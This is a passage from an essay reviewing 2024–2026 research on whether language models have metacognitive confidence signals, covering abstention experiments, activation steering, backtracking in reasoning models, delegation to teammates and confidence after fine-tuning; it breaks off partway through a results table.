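The researchers argue that a first-order system can't judge its own answer wrong, because the signal that selected the answer also favours it. Gemma sometimes rejects its own answers, so they conclude that its confidence is second-order.

That argument works for a choice between two options, but a trivia question has many possible answers. In the village school example, "March" was the most probable month at 31%, so a first-order system that chose it would still give it a 69% chance of being wrong. Asked whether March was correct, the system could reasonably answer no, even though no other month was more probable. A model's rejection of its own answer is therefore weak evidence of a second variable. The failure of log-probability to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject is much better evidence.

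Fleming and Daw's comparison weakens the argument further, because their postdecisional model detects errors without a separate evaluator. A language model gets no new evidence about the world after it answers, but it does perform more computation, which could refine the signal that selected the answer. The lack of an effect at the colon before the answer counts somewhat against this possibility. A direct test would check whether the choice itself serves as evidence, which it does only in the second-order model. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing an answer inflated a model's confidence in it. This fits the second-order model, but a general bias towards its own answers would also produce it.

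Another objection is that a model checking its answer may just be making a first-order prediction about a new question. When Gemma verifies an answer, it outputs Y or N, whichever is more probable. Suppose a model's most probable answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. The same model might still give "no" a high probability after "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", since people who write about that question usually do so to correct the mistake. The second output would contradict the first and look like error detection, but the model could have learned each from text separately, without monitoring how it arrived at an answer.

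The timing of the signal answers part of this objection. Gemma's evaluation was already present at the line break, before the model had reached the instruction to verify, so the yes-or-no question can't have produced it. However, evaluating any answer it reads would help a model predict the text that follows, since a correction, for instance, is more likely after a wrong answer. The evaluation could therefore form automatically and still not depend on who gave the answer.

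Gemma also judged answers it hadn't produced. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions, and the prompt attributed them to a "candidate". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were clearly wrong but on the right topic, and 2% of those from an unrelated field. This shows that Gemma can evaluate an answer without having produced it. On the same questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, but that doesn't necessarily mean it favours its own work. Gemma could answer most of these questions, so it often had the knowledge to reject a candidate's mistake, and it may have lacked that knowledge on the questions it got wrong.

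The researchers compare generating an answer to recall and evaluating it to recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong, because recall and recognition depend on partly different processes. Similarly, a model could reject an answer it has just given, using the same stored knowledge. But a person who recognises that Canberra is the capital of Australia is making a judgment about Australia, and could judge anyone's answer the same way. Hart's experiments treated recognition as separate from the feeling of knowing, and used it to test whether that feeling had been accurate. Recognition could still involve a feeling, since people often recognise things by their familiarity.

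Fleming and Daw's theory offers a defence, since it would lead us to expect one process for both kinds of answer. They describe evaluating oneself as "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". In a later review, Fleming describes confidence in one's decisions as an inference informed by a model of one's own cognitive system, which may be inaccurate. On this view, the evaluator needs some information about the chooser's reliability. In the worked case, that information is the 5.3 that raised the person's confidence from 8% to 32%. Evidence that Gemma can judge whether an answer fits a question doesn't establish that it also takes its own reliability into account.

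Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "second-order". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call a computation second-order only if it represents something about the model's own first-order states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They note that a state can vary with another state without being about it. For example, a model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. They add that accurate reports can't show whether a computation is second-order, because first-order processes can produce identical reports. Gemma's evaluation may well not meet their standard. But a functional epistemic feeling doesn't have to represent one's own mind, so a partly independent evaluation would be enough here if it tracks how well the model's own processing is going.

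If Gemma's confidence were independent of its token probabilities, it would be less like human certainty in one respect. Human certainty partly reflects how easily an answer came to mind, and confidence read off the token probabilities would be more similar to that.

### Confidence before an answer

If Gemma's second-order confidence comes from rereading, a model that has to judge its knowledge before answering should look more first-order. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with that probability. After training, the correlation on new topics was 0.73.

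Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned to predict. For each question, they calculated how consistent the model's answers would be,

C = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. C is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability, and 1 if it always chooses the same one. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of 1%.

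On topics far from the training questions, the models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model tested on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. This model was often confident about questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level for four options, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. This resembles the floor in Fleming and Daw's first-order model, where confidence can't fall below one half in a choice between two options.

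The pattern changed on arithmetic, where the training and test questions were more alike. The same model's predictions there correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so training can enable a model to predict its confident errors, at least on familiar kinds of question. These results fit the idea that a model needs a finished answer to evaluate before it can rate that answer as wrong. The comparison with Gemma is loose, though, because Yax and colleagues retrained their models to make the predictions, and the retrained versions could no longer answer the questions.

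The evidence for a separate evaluation comes from few models. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had a weaker effect, and ran several of them on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. Swapping or restoring the activation after Magistral's answer changed its confidence, but erasing it did not. Information about confidence built up during the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as after the answer. The study of error detection used only Gemma and Qwen. There are no comparable results for the strongest current models, whose developers don't give outside researchers the access to activations that these experiments require.

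## Whether the signals control what a model does

To control what a model does, a state must change whether the model answers, checks its work or keeps searching. A model could rate its confidence in an answer at 40% and give the answer anyway, reporting its doubt without using it. The state that forms after Gemma's answers changes its confidence ratings, but that alone doesn't show that the state controls what Gemma does.

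A signal can predict what a model does without causing it. Suppose a model declines most questions about obscure villages, and its next-token probabilities for those questions are flat. The flatness predicts the refusals, but the topic may cause both. To show causation, researchers have to change the signal while keeping the question the same.

Sometimes a signal affects the outcome only because a program outside the model acts on it. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built such a program for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The program uses entropy to detect when the model has settled on an answer, then stops reasoning that would otherwise have continued. This shortened the text by 11.1%. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a probe to do the same and cut up to 80%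 of the text on one set of exam questions, with similar accuracy.

### Choosing whether to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a four-phase experiment on whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. The main results come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers also tested DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B, and used Gemma for steering.

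In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options each, and got 63.7% right. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. The raw probabilities were too high, so they first divided the underlying scores by a constant, which brought the probabilities closer to the actual accuracy without changing which option ranked first. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-step verbal scale. It could not abstain in this phase, so neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

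Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was slightly higher, at 69.1%, but its correct answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%. People who withhold answers face the same trade-off.

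To relate abstention to confidence, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bC))

where C is the Phase 1 confidence, and a and b are constants. The model abstains half the time when C equals a/b, which acts as an implicit threshold. The researchers put GPT-4o's threshold at about 77%, using a version of the equation that also included the difficulty of the question. That figure is less firm than it looks, because their constants for confidence alone, 2.746 and 4.871, give a threshold of 56%. In either case, GPT-4o abstained less often when it had been more confident. Near the middle of the curve, ten more points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely.

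Confidence also had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. The others were the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and a numerical summary of its topic and wording. This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't merely abstaining on hard questions, but the Wikipedia and summary measures were crude. The summary retained only 23% of the variation in the fuller description of the questions, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions. A finer measure of topic might have had a larger effect.

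Confidence also predicted abstention much less well than it does in people. Gemma's AUROC was 0.68, which corresponds to a gamma correlation of about 0.36. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, students' confidence predicted their decisions to report an answer with gammas above 0.9. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the students rated the answers they were deciding whether to report, while Gemma's confidence came from a different prompt.

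### Steering Gemma towards confidence

Phase 3 tested causation. The researchers recorded Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer, in the prompt that allowed it to abstain. For each question they calculated a margin,

m = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining)

They made a steering vector from the difference between 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. Then they added or subtracted it while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Even at the highest strength, the change was only 6% of the activation's usual size.

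Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. With the strongest push towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly, so the added confidence led it to attempt questions it was less able to answer. Familiar wording has a similar effect on people.

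The researchers then estimated that 67.1% of the steering effect came from shifting probability between the answers and the abstain option, and 26.2% from changing how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. They concluded that confidence drives abstention.

Much of this result may hold by construction. Gemma outputs whichever option has the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when m is negative. The steering vector therefore contrasts questions on which Gemma was far from abstaining with questions on which it was close to abstaining. The probability shift that explains 67.1% of the effect is the change in m itself. Without steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 37% and the abstain option had 25%, a margin of 12 points. If steering changes these to 30% and 34%, the margin becomes −4 points and Gemma abstains. Explaining the abstention by the change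 in margin only restates that the abstain option became more probable than the best answer. A vector that made Gemma more likely to output "5", the number of the abstain option, could give similar figures even if it had nothing to do with certainty.

Two details count against that reading. The two groups of questions differed more in the probability of the best answer (64% against 29%) than in the probability of abstaining (12% against 27%). The effect was also largest at layer 31 of 62, whereas a vector that only promoted the token "5" should work at least as well near the output. But the researchers compared steering with no steering, not with a random vector of the same length. Phase 3 shows that something in Gemma's middle layers affects whether it abstains, but doesn't establish that this is confidence.

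Any test that puts an abstain option beside the answers has a further difficulty. The model can abstain because its probabilities are spread out, even if nothing in it assesses the spread. Suppose the abstain option always has a probability of 25%. If one answer has 60% and the other three have 5% each, the model gives the first answer. If the four answers have 18.75% each, the model abstains. The same could happen in conversation if "March" has a probability of 31% and the opening of "I don't know" has 35%.

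This would still be a limited kind of control, because changing the spread would change whether the model answers. If Carruthers is right, a monkey that skips a hard pattern may be doing little more than this. But competition between possible outputs alone would not give the model a state that could also lead it to check an answer or give a vaguer one.

### Thresholds and penalties

In Phase 4, the researchers told each model when to abstain. The model had to estimate silently its chance of being right, answer if the chance was above a threshold T, and otherwise ask an all-knowing model for help. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly and had 80% confidence in an answer would switch to abstaining when T passed 80%. The researchers described the actual switching point, where a model abstains half the time, with a line:

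switching point = shift + scale × confidence

For GPT-4o, the shift was −97.6 and the scale was 1.80, so at 80% confidence it switched at a threshold of about 46%, which was too cautious. It also gave its own confidence nearly twice as much weight as the instructed threshold.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Scale | Switching point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | 46% |
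| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | 76% |

In Phase 4, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a given threshold, they abstained more when their Phase 1 confidence was low. People behave similarly, withholding more answers when accuracy matters more. The thresholds certainly caused some of the abstention, because the researchers set them. Confidence was only a predictor in this phase, though, and competition between outputs could explain the pattern if a higher threshold makes the abstain option more probable. Phase 4 mainly adds evidence of flexibility, since a fixed habit of declining certain questions would not change with the threshold.

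This flexibility depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model rephrase the prompt in 20 ways, and 13 of these versions produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. They used the version with the highest abstention rate.

Models do much worse when they have to work out the threshold themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and took away λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c can expect to score c − λ(1 − c) if it answers, so answering pays only when

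c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence required to answer is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on question sets that included the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. The models abstained about as rarely with a penalty of 100 as with a penalty of 0.1. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

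A simple program did better by applying the formula to the models' stated confidence. For penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, it raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models didn't act on. But it was too high, so the program's scores were still negative for all ten models, while a model that always abstained would have scored zero. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on questions it often got wrong.

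These results do not necessarily contradict Phase 4, where the prompt stated the threshold and the model only had to apply it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model had to infer from the penalty that it should sometimes abstain. A student facing a large deduction for wrong answers would normally leave more blanks, even if nobody told her how sure she should be before answering.

### Confidence recorded before there was an option to abstain

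The verbal ratings from Phase 1 provide some evidence against simple competition between outputs. They separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities. Yet in all four models, adding the ratings improved predictions of abstention that already used the token probabilities and the rival predictors. If abstention depended only on how probability was spread over the options, we might expect a rating from a separate prompt to add little. However, two imperfect measures of the same quantity usually predict better together than either does alone, so the ratings could have improved the predictions without reflecting a separate influence on abstention.

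The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its Phase 1 answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in confidence from token probabilities and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Probes at the last token of the question, before the options, explained none of the variation in either measure. So this confidence came from processing the options, not from a quick impression of the question like the one behind Reder's feeling of knowing.

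The same activations predicted which questions Gemma would abstain on in Phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. Gemma had no abstain option when they recorded these activations, so the result can't be an effect of that option's probability. However, this prediction doesn't show that the activations cause Gemma to abstain.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. A later prompt gave the model that answer and asked whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran took a direction specific to verbal confidence from the first-stage activations. Steering along it changed how often the model abstained in the second stage. The direction can't have represented just the probability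 of abstaining, because abstaining wasn't an option when the activations were recorded. This makes the result better evidence of control than the larger effect in Phase 3.

However, the state behind verbal confidence may not be quite what people mean by certainty. In four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicted the decision to commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. When Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence shared with token probabilities, the rest still predicted the decision but was barely related to correctness. Verbal confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash.

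Kumaran therefore interprets verbal confidence as a sign of "commit-readiness", the model's readiness to stand by its answer. People are often ready to stand by the answer "Sydney" too, but their readiness reflects how easily the name came to mind as they thought. A talkative person may stand by every answer, however the thinking went. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart in a model by varying how easily it can produce an answer, while keeping the question's topic and tone the same, and seeing whether its readiness to commit changes.

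### Handing a question to a teammate

Competition between outputs is also less of a problem if the model decides whether to answer before it can give an answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) includes such a test. Its main experiment, the Delegate Game, adapts research in which animals can skip difficult trials. The model tries to maximise the number of questions that it and an imaginary teammate get right, by either answering each question itself or delegating it to the teammate. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's ability.

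Ackerman had already asked the models the same questions without a teammate. A model that uses its own confidence should delegate the ones it got wrong more often. But it could also do so by noticing that a question looks hard. To allow for this, Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing the influence of other variables. With one such variable z, the partial correlation between x and y is

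(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose whether a model answers a question itself correlates at 0.4 with whether it gets the question right, and both correlate at 0.5 with how easy the question looks. Controlling for how easy the question looks leaves a partial correlation of (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.2, which is half the original correlation. Ackerman controlled for the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question, and the share of characters that weren't letters. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

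The experiment covered factual and scientific questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Many models had a positive partial correlation between whether they had answered correctly earlier and whether they chose to answer, but the highest was 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly for their overall ability.

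Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong, so Ackerman also used the entropy of the models' earlier multiple-choice answers where token probabilities were available. The partial correlations between low entropy and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5. This suggests that the models use some internal correlate of token probability, although they often didn't use it well. The surface features together influenced the decision at least as much as confidence did, and sometimes misled the models. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate ever scored higher together than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

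Some models also seemed reluctant to delegate, regardless of their confidence. Most OpenAI models answered too often themselves even when the teammate had been right every time, which Ackerman suspects is a result of training. A similar reluctance can keep people from acting on a feeling, as when someone who knows he is lost won't ask for directions.

Ackerman also tested some of the models that had done well on a version in which the model output only its decision to answer or delegate. If it chose to answer, it was given the question again in a later prompt. The correlation with entropy was smaller but generally remained, so competition between the answers and the option to delegate may explain some of the original effect, but probably not all of it. The evidence is still correlational because Ackerman didn't alter the models' activations.

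In a second game, Ackerman told models that an earlier answer of theirs was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing them the original. To succeed, a model had to predict what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again, but the increase was at most half of what perfect prediction would give. The models that did well at this were not always the ones that had done well at delegating. Similarly, a person can know that she has a name in memory without being able to recall it.

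### Doubt and backtracking

Reasoning models often propose an answer, then write "Wait" or "But" and start checking it. Researchers call this backtracking, and it resembles what people do when they finish a sum and sense a mistake. If an internal state of uncertainty causes backtracking, that state controls whether the model checks its answer as well as whether it gives one.

Token entropy is an obvious candidate, since *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "wait", "check" and "maybe" are among the most common words where entropy is highest. But *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) points out that writing "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12" involves choosing whether to use a connecting word, which one to use, and what total to give. Entropy at "Wait" may be high only because "Hmm" would have done as well. *Fork Where the Model Changes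 Its Mind* (2026) describes a long solution to a maths problem in which six of the ten points chosen for high entropy came after the outcome was settled. Every continuation sampled from those six points reached the right answer.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that whether a model backtracked after proposing an answer was significantly related to a direction in its activations derived from verbal confidence, but not to the entropy of the sentence that proposed the answer. They studied three open models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. Much of the models' checking looks unnecessary. In 84 to 89% of attempts, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but repeated it five to nine times on average before stopping.

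The researchers stopped a model after each proposal, had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and made a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings. They then steered the models at the ends of proposals without asking for a rating. Subtracting the vector made words such as "Wait" 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next, and adding it made them 22 to 34 points less likely. When they kept steering as the model continued, adding the vector removed about four further proposals and 1,323 tokens on average, while subtracting it added nearly five proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little at the steering strengths they chose.

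In one example, Olmo proposed 107 as the answer to a competition problem, then expressed doubt because the problem came from an olympiad. With added confidence, it affirmed 107, the correct answer, and finished.

This result avoids the main problem with Phase 3, because the confidence vector came from ratings rather than from decisions to backtrack. The researchers also made a second vector from the difference between proposals after which the model stopped and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did but had far less effect on ratings. For Olmo, ratings differed by 1.1 points on the ten-point scale between adding and subtracting the second vector, compared with 4.7 for the confidence vector. One explanation is that the second vector acts mainly on words such as "However", while the confidence vector changes an earlier state that affects both the ratings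 and the checking.

The experiment also helps with the objection that typing "but wait" can make a model recheck its work whatever its state, because changing the activation changed whether the model wrote "Wait" while the question and the working stayed the same. Words still matter, since when the researchers added a confident sentence after the proposal, all three models finished soon afterwards more often than they did after steering at a single token. But replacing a proposal with a more confident sentence hardly changed the chance of backtracking in two of the models.

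Cheng and colleagues warn that the confidence direction may affect models less in ordinary use than it does under steering. Without steering, the correlation between a model's rating and whether it stopped was only 0.15. The position of the activations along the confidence direction correlated more strongly with stopping in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but showed no correlation in the third model. Models also sometimes stopped without being confident, after writing that they had already spent a long time on the problem.

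Other work supports a link between backtracking and uncertainty, but less directly. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where probes detected a large change in which answer the model favoured. They take this as evidence that backtracking reflects real uncertainty and not a habit of sounding thoughtful. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector taken from a model before its reasoning training could make the trained version backtrack, and not simply by making words like "wait" more probable. Training may therefore have connected backtracking to a state that already existed, though the experiment doesn't establish that this state is uncertainty.

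People with a strong feeling of knowing usually search longer for an answer, whereas these models stopped sooner when researchers increased their confidence. The findings are compatible because the human feeling comes before an answer, and the researchers steered the models after one. The models' added confidence is closer to human certainty. None of these backtracking experiments shows a model that keeps searching because it is close to an answer, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

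Some models can also switch answers without writing out any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in its activations before choosing among four options. On 32% of the questions, it favoured one option for several steps and then switched to another. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the reversals don't show that the model doubted its first choice, because further computation could have strengthened a better option without assessing the first.

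## Whether one signal is shared across tasks and kept up to date

When Cheng and colleagues steered reasoning models towards low confidence, the models rated their answers lower and checked them more. One state therefore seemed to affect two kinds of behaviour, as feelings often do in people. Someone who feels unsure of the way to a restaurant may set off early, look at a map, and tell a friend not to follow her. Better evidence, such as a road sign, overrides the feeling, and it fades once she has learned the route.

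To be integrated, a signal must be used across many tasks, be sensitive to other evidence, and be kept up to date. A signal in a model could have any one of these properties without the others.

### Use in different tasks

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tested for a shared signal in an open model from Meta. The researchers had the model answer factual multiple-choice questions and found directions in its activations that varied with how uncertain it was between the options. The same directions also tracked uncertainty on other collections of questions, and when the model stated its confidence or decided whether to delegate a question. Shifting the activations along these directions changed how often the model delegated.

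These directions came from ordinary answering, so they can't simply reflect the difference between questions the model delegated and questions it kept. That circularity weakened the main steering result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. But the directions also became linked to outputs about abstaining, so steering may work partly by making those outputs more likely.

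The researchers also tried ablation, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding to it. If u is a vector of length one along the direction, ablation replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Ablation had weaker and more selective effects than steering. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. Ablation may have had less effect because Llama holds the same information about its uncertainty in other directions, in which case it could still be using a shared signal. Or Llama may normally decide whether to delegate based on something else, such as the topic, and then the shared signal matters less than the steering results suggest.

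If a model uses one signal for two confidence tasks, we might expect training on one to improve the other. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the other, it read two questions, chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly, and then answered both.

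To produce the training examples, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the most common one. For example, if eight agreed and the model was right on only 35% of questions with that much agreement, it learned to state a confidence of about 0.35. For the comparison task, it learned to choose the question with the more consistent answers. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia.

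The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on three kinds of question that were absent from its training.

| Training | Common misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Training a model to state its confidence also helped on new subjects, but did not help it compare questions and pick the one with the more consistent answers. Training on these comparisons did not improve stated confidence either. Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini at both. It also improved Llama's stated confidence, but Llama's comparisons were slightly worse than after comparison training alone.

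Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learns the tasks as distinct routines and not as two expressions of one signal. But both tasks could still draw on a single signal, since training could correct how the model reports it in one task without correcting how it reports it in the other. The tasks also differ in timing. The model compares the questions before answering them, which resembles a feeling of knowing, but it states its confidence after answering, which is closer to certainty. A person can have one of these feelings without the other, so a lack of transfer between the tasks isn't surprising.

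In another experiment, training did transfer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B to either answer or delegate, using examples labelled only with the choice. Afterwards, the confidence it stated in a separate task matched its uncertainty over the answer options more closely, although the training had contained no confidence ratings. The researchers think the model already had the signal and that training connected it to decisions and reports. When they intervened on related directions, the model's stated confidence changed but its accuracy was mostly preserved.

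Transfer between subjects also depends on what a model has learned to predict. Yax and colleagues gave models confidence training on each of five question sets and tested them on all five. The models learned to predict their accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but only the consistency of their answers on other kinds. For example, models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine their predictions followed consistency. The more a question differed from those in training, the more closely the predictions matched consistency rather than accuracy.

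Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because it uses a property of the model's own state that is available for any question. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because the model has learned from its record which topics it does well on, as an outside observer could. When the researchers placed their probe in the middle of the network instead of at its end, the model could still track consistency but had largely lost the ability to track accuracy. The models therefore weren't just inferring consistency from the final output scores. Consistency is the better candidate for a shared signal, even though it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

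There may also be several shared signals. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models learn more than one kind of uncertainty, and that the middle layers usually best predict whether an answer will be correct. *U-Space* (2026) steered a model along four directions for different categories of uncertainty, one at a time. Adding the direction for ambiguity while the model was reasoning made it lose confidence in the targeted passage. Kumaran's distinction between verbal confidence and log-probability also suggests more than one signal.

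A model could have several signals that each pass the integration test. People can feel that a face is familiar without feeling that they know the name, and each feeling can affect more than one decision. But a signal that affects only one kind of output would fail the test, however many other signals the model had.

### Combining confidence with advice

Suppose a model is 60% sure that Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia. An adviser who is right 80% of the time on such questions then recommends Sydney. If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives odds for Canberra of

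(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375

which is a probability of 27%. Had the adviser recommended Canberra, the odds would have been 6 and the probability 86%. The adviser's agreement multiplies the odds by four and disagreement divides them by four, so both should count equally on this scale.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to such advice in *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. A model answered a question, received advice, and answered again. The researchers could hide the first answer from the model, which they couldn't do with a person who remembered it. When the first answer was visible, models were more confident in it and less likely to change it. The models also gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, which departs from Bayes' rule. A model can therefore seem too attached to its first answer, yet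 change it too easily when contradicted.

Models are more confident in an answer presented as their own, even when nobody gives advice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six open models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in the same answers when the prompt attributed them to a user. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was marked as the model's own, and attributing it to the user made confidence better calibrated.

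The label of who gave an answer affects the models' confidence in it, which bears on whether checking their own answer is the same as judging anyone's. A person who counts her own past choice as evidence has reason to treat it differently from someone else's, but only to the extent that her choices are reliable. Here the extra confidence mostly made calibration worse. The models seem to give the label the wrong weight when they combine it with their assessment of the answer.

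*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a proposed answer sways a model more when the model already gives it some support. The effect also depends on how competent the model is at the problem and on what the prompt says about the source. The same evidence can help with problems the model finds hard and mislead it on problems it could have solved alone. Integration requires this sort of dependence on other information. But a proposed answer can still determine the model's final answer after the model has checked and explicitly rejected it, which suggests that the assessment doesn't always control the outcome.

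*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models in a simulated trial, where they received evidence in stages and decided whether to convict. Large models' decisions correlated moderately with the predictions of Bayes' rule. But the models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order shouldn't matter. Because the models were judging a defendant's guilt and not their own knowledge, these results show only that models combine evidence imperfectly in general.

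People's decisions to seek advice also depend on both their own confidence and what they know about the adviser. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning asked an AI system for advice less often, and those who were more confident in the system asked more often. The two effects were similar in size and independent of each other. A model in Ackerman's game with a teammate should similarly weigh both its own chance of being right and the teammate's.

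### Keeping up with new knowledge

A model can gain knowledge from its prompt or from further training. Its confidence often responds to the prompt, as when a relevant article raised P(IK) in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. Knowledge gained in training is harder for confidence to track, because training changes the model's weights, and later conversations contain no sign that the model now knows more.

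Fu and colleagues tested this case with six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They trained each model on answers to trivia questions, then gave it other trivia questions. They asked the model whether it could answer each one, and compared the probability it gave to "yes" with whether its answer was correct. In some runs, they then also trained the model to make this judgment.

| Model | Accuracy before → after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgment training too |
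|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

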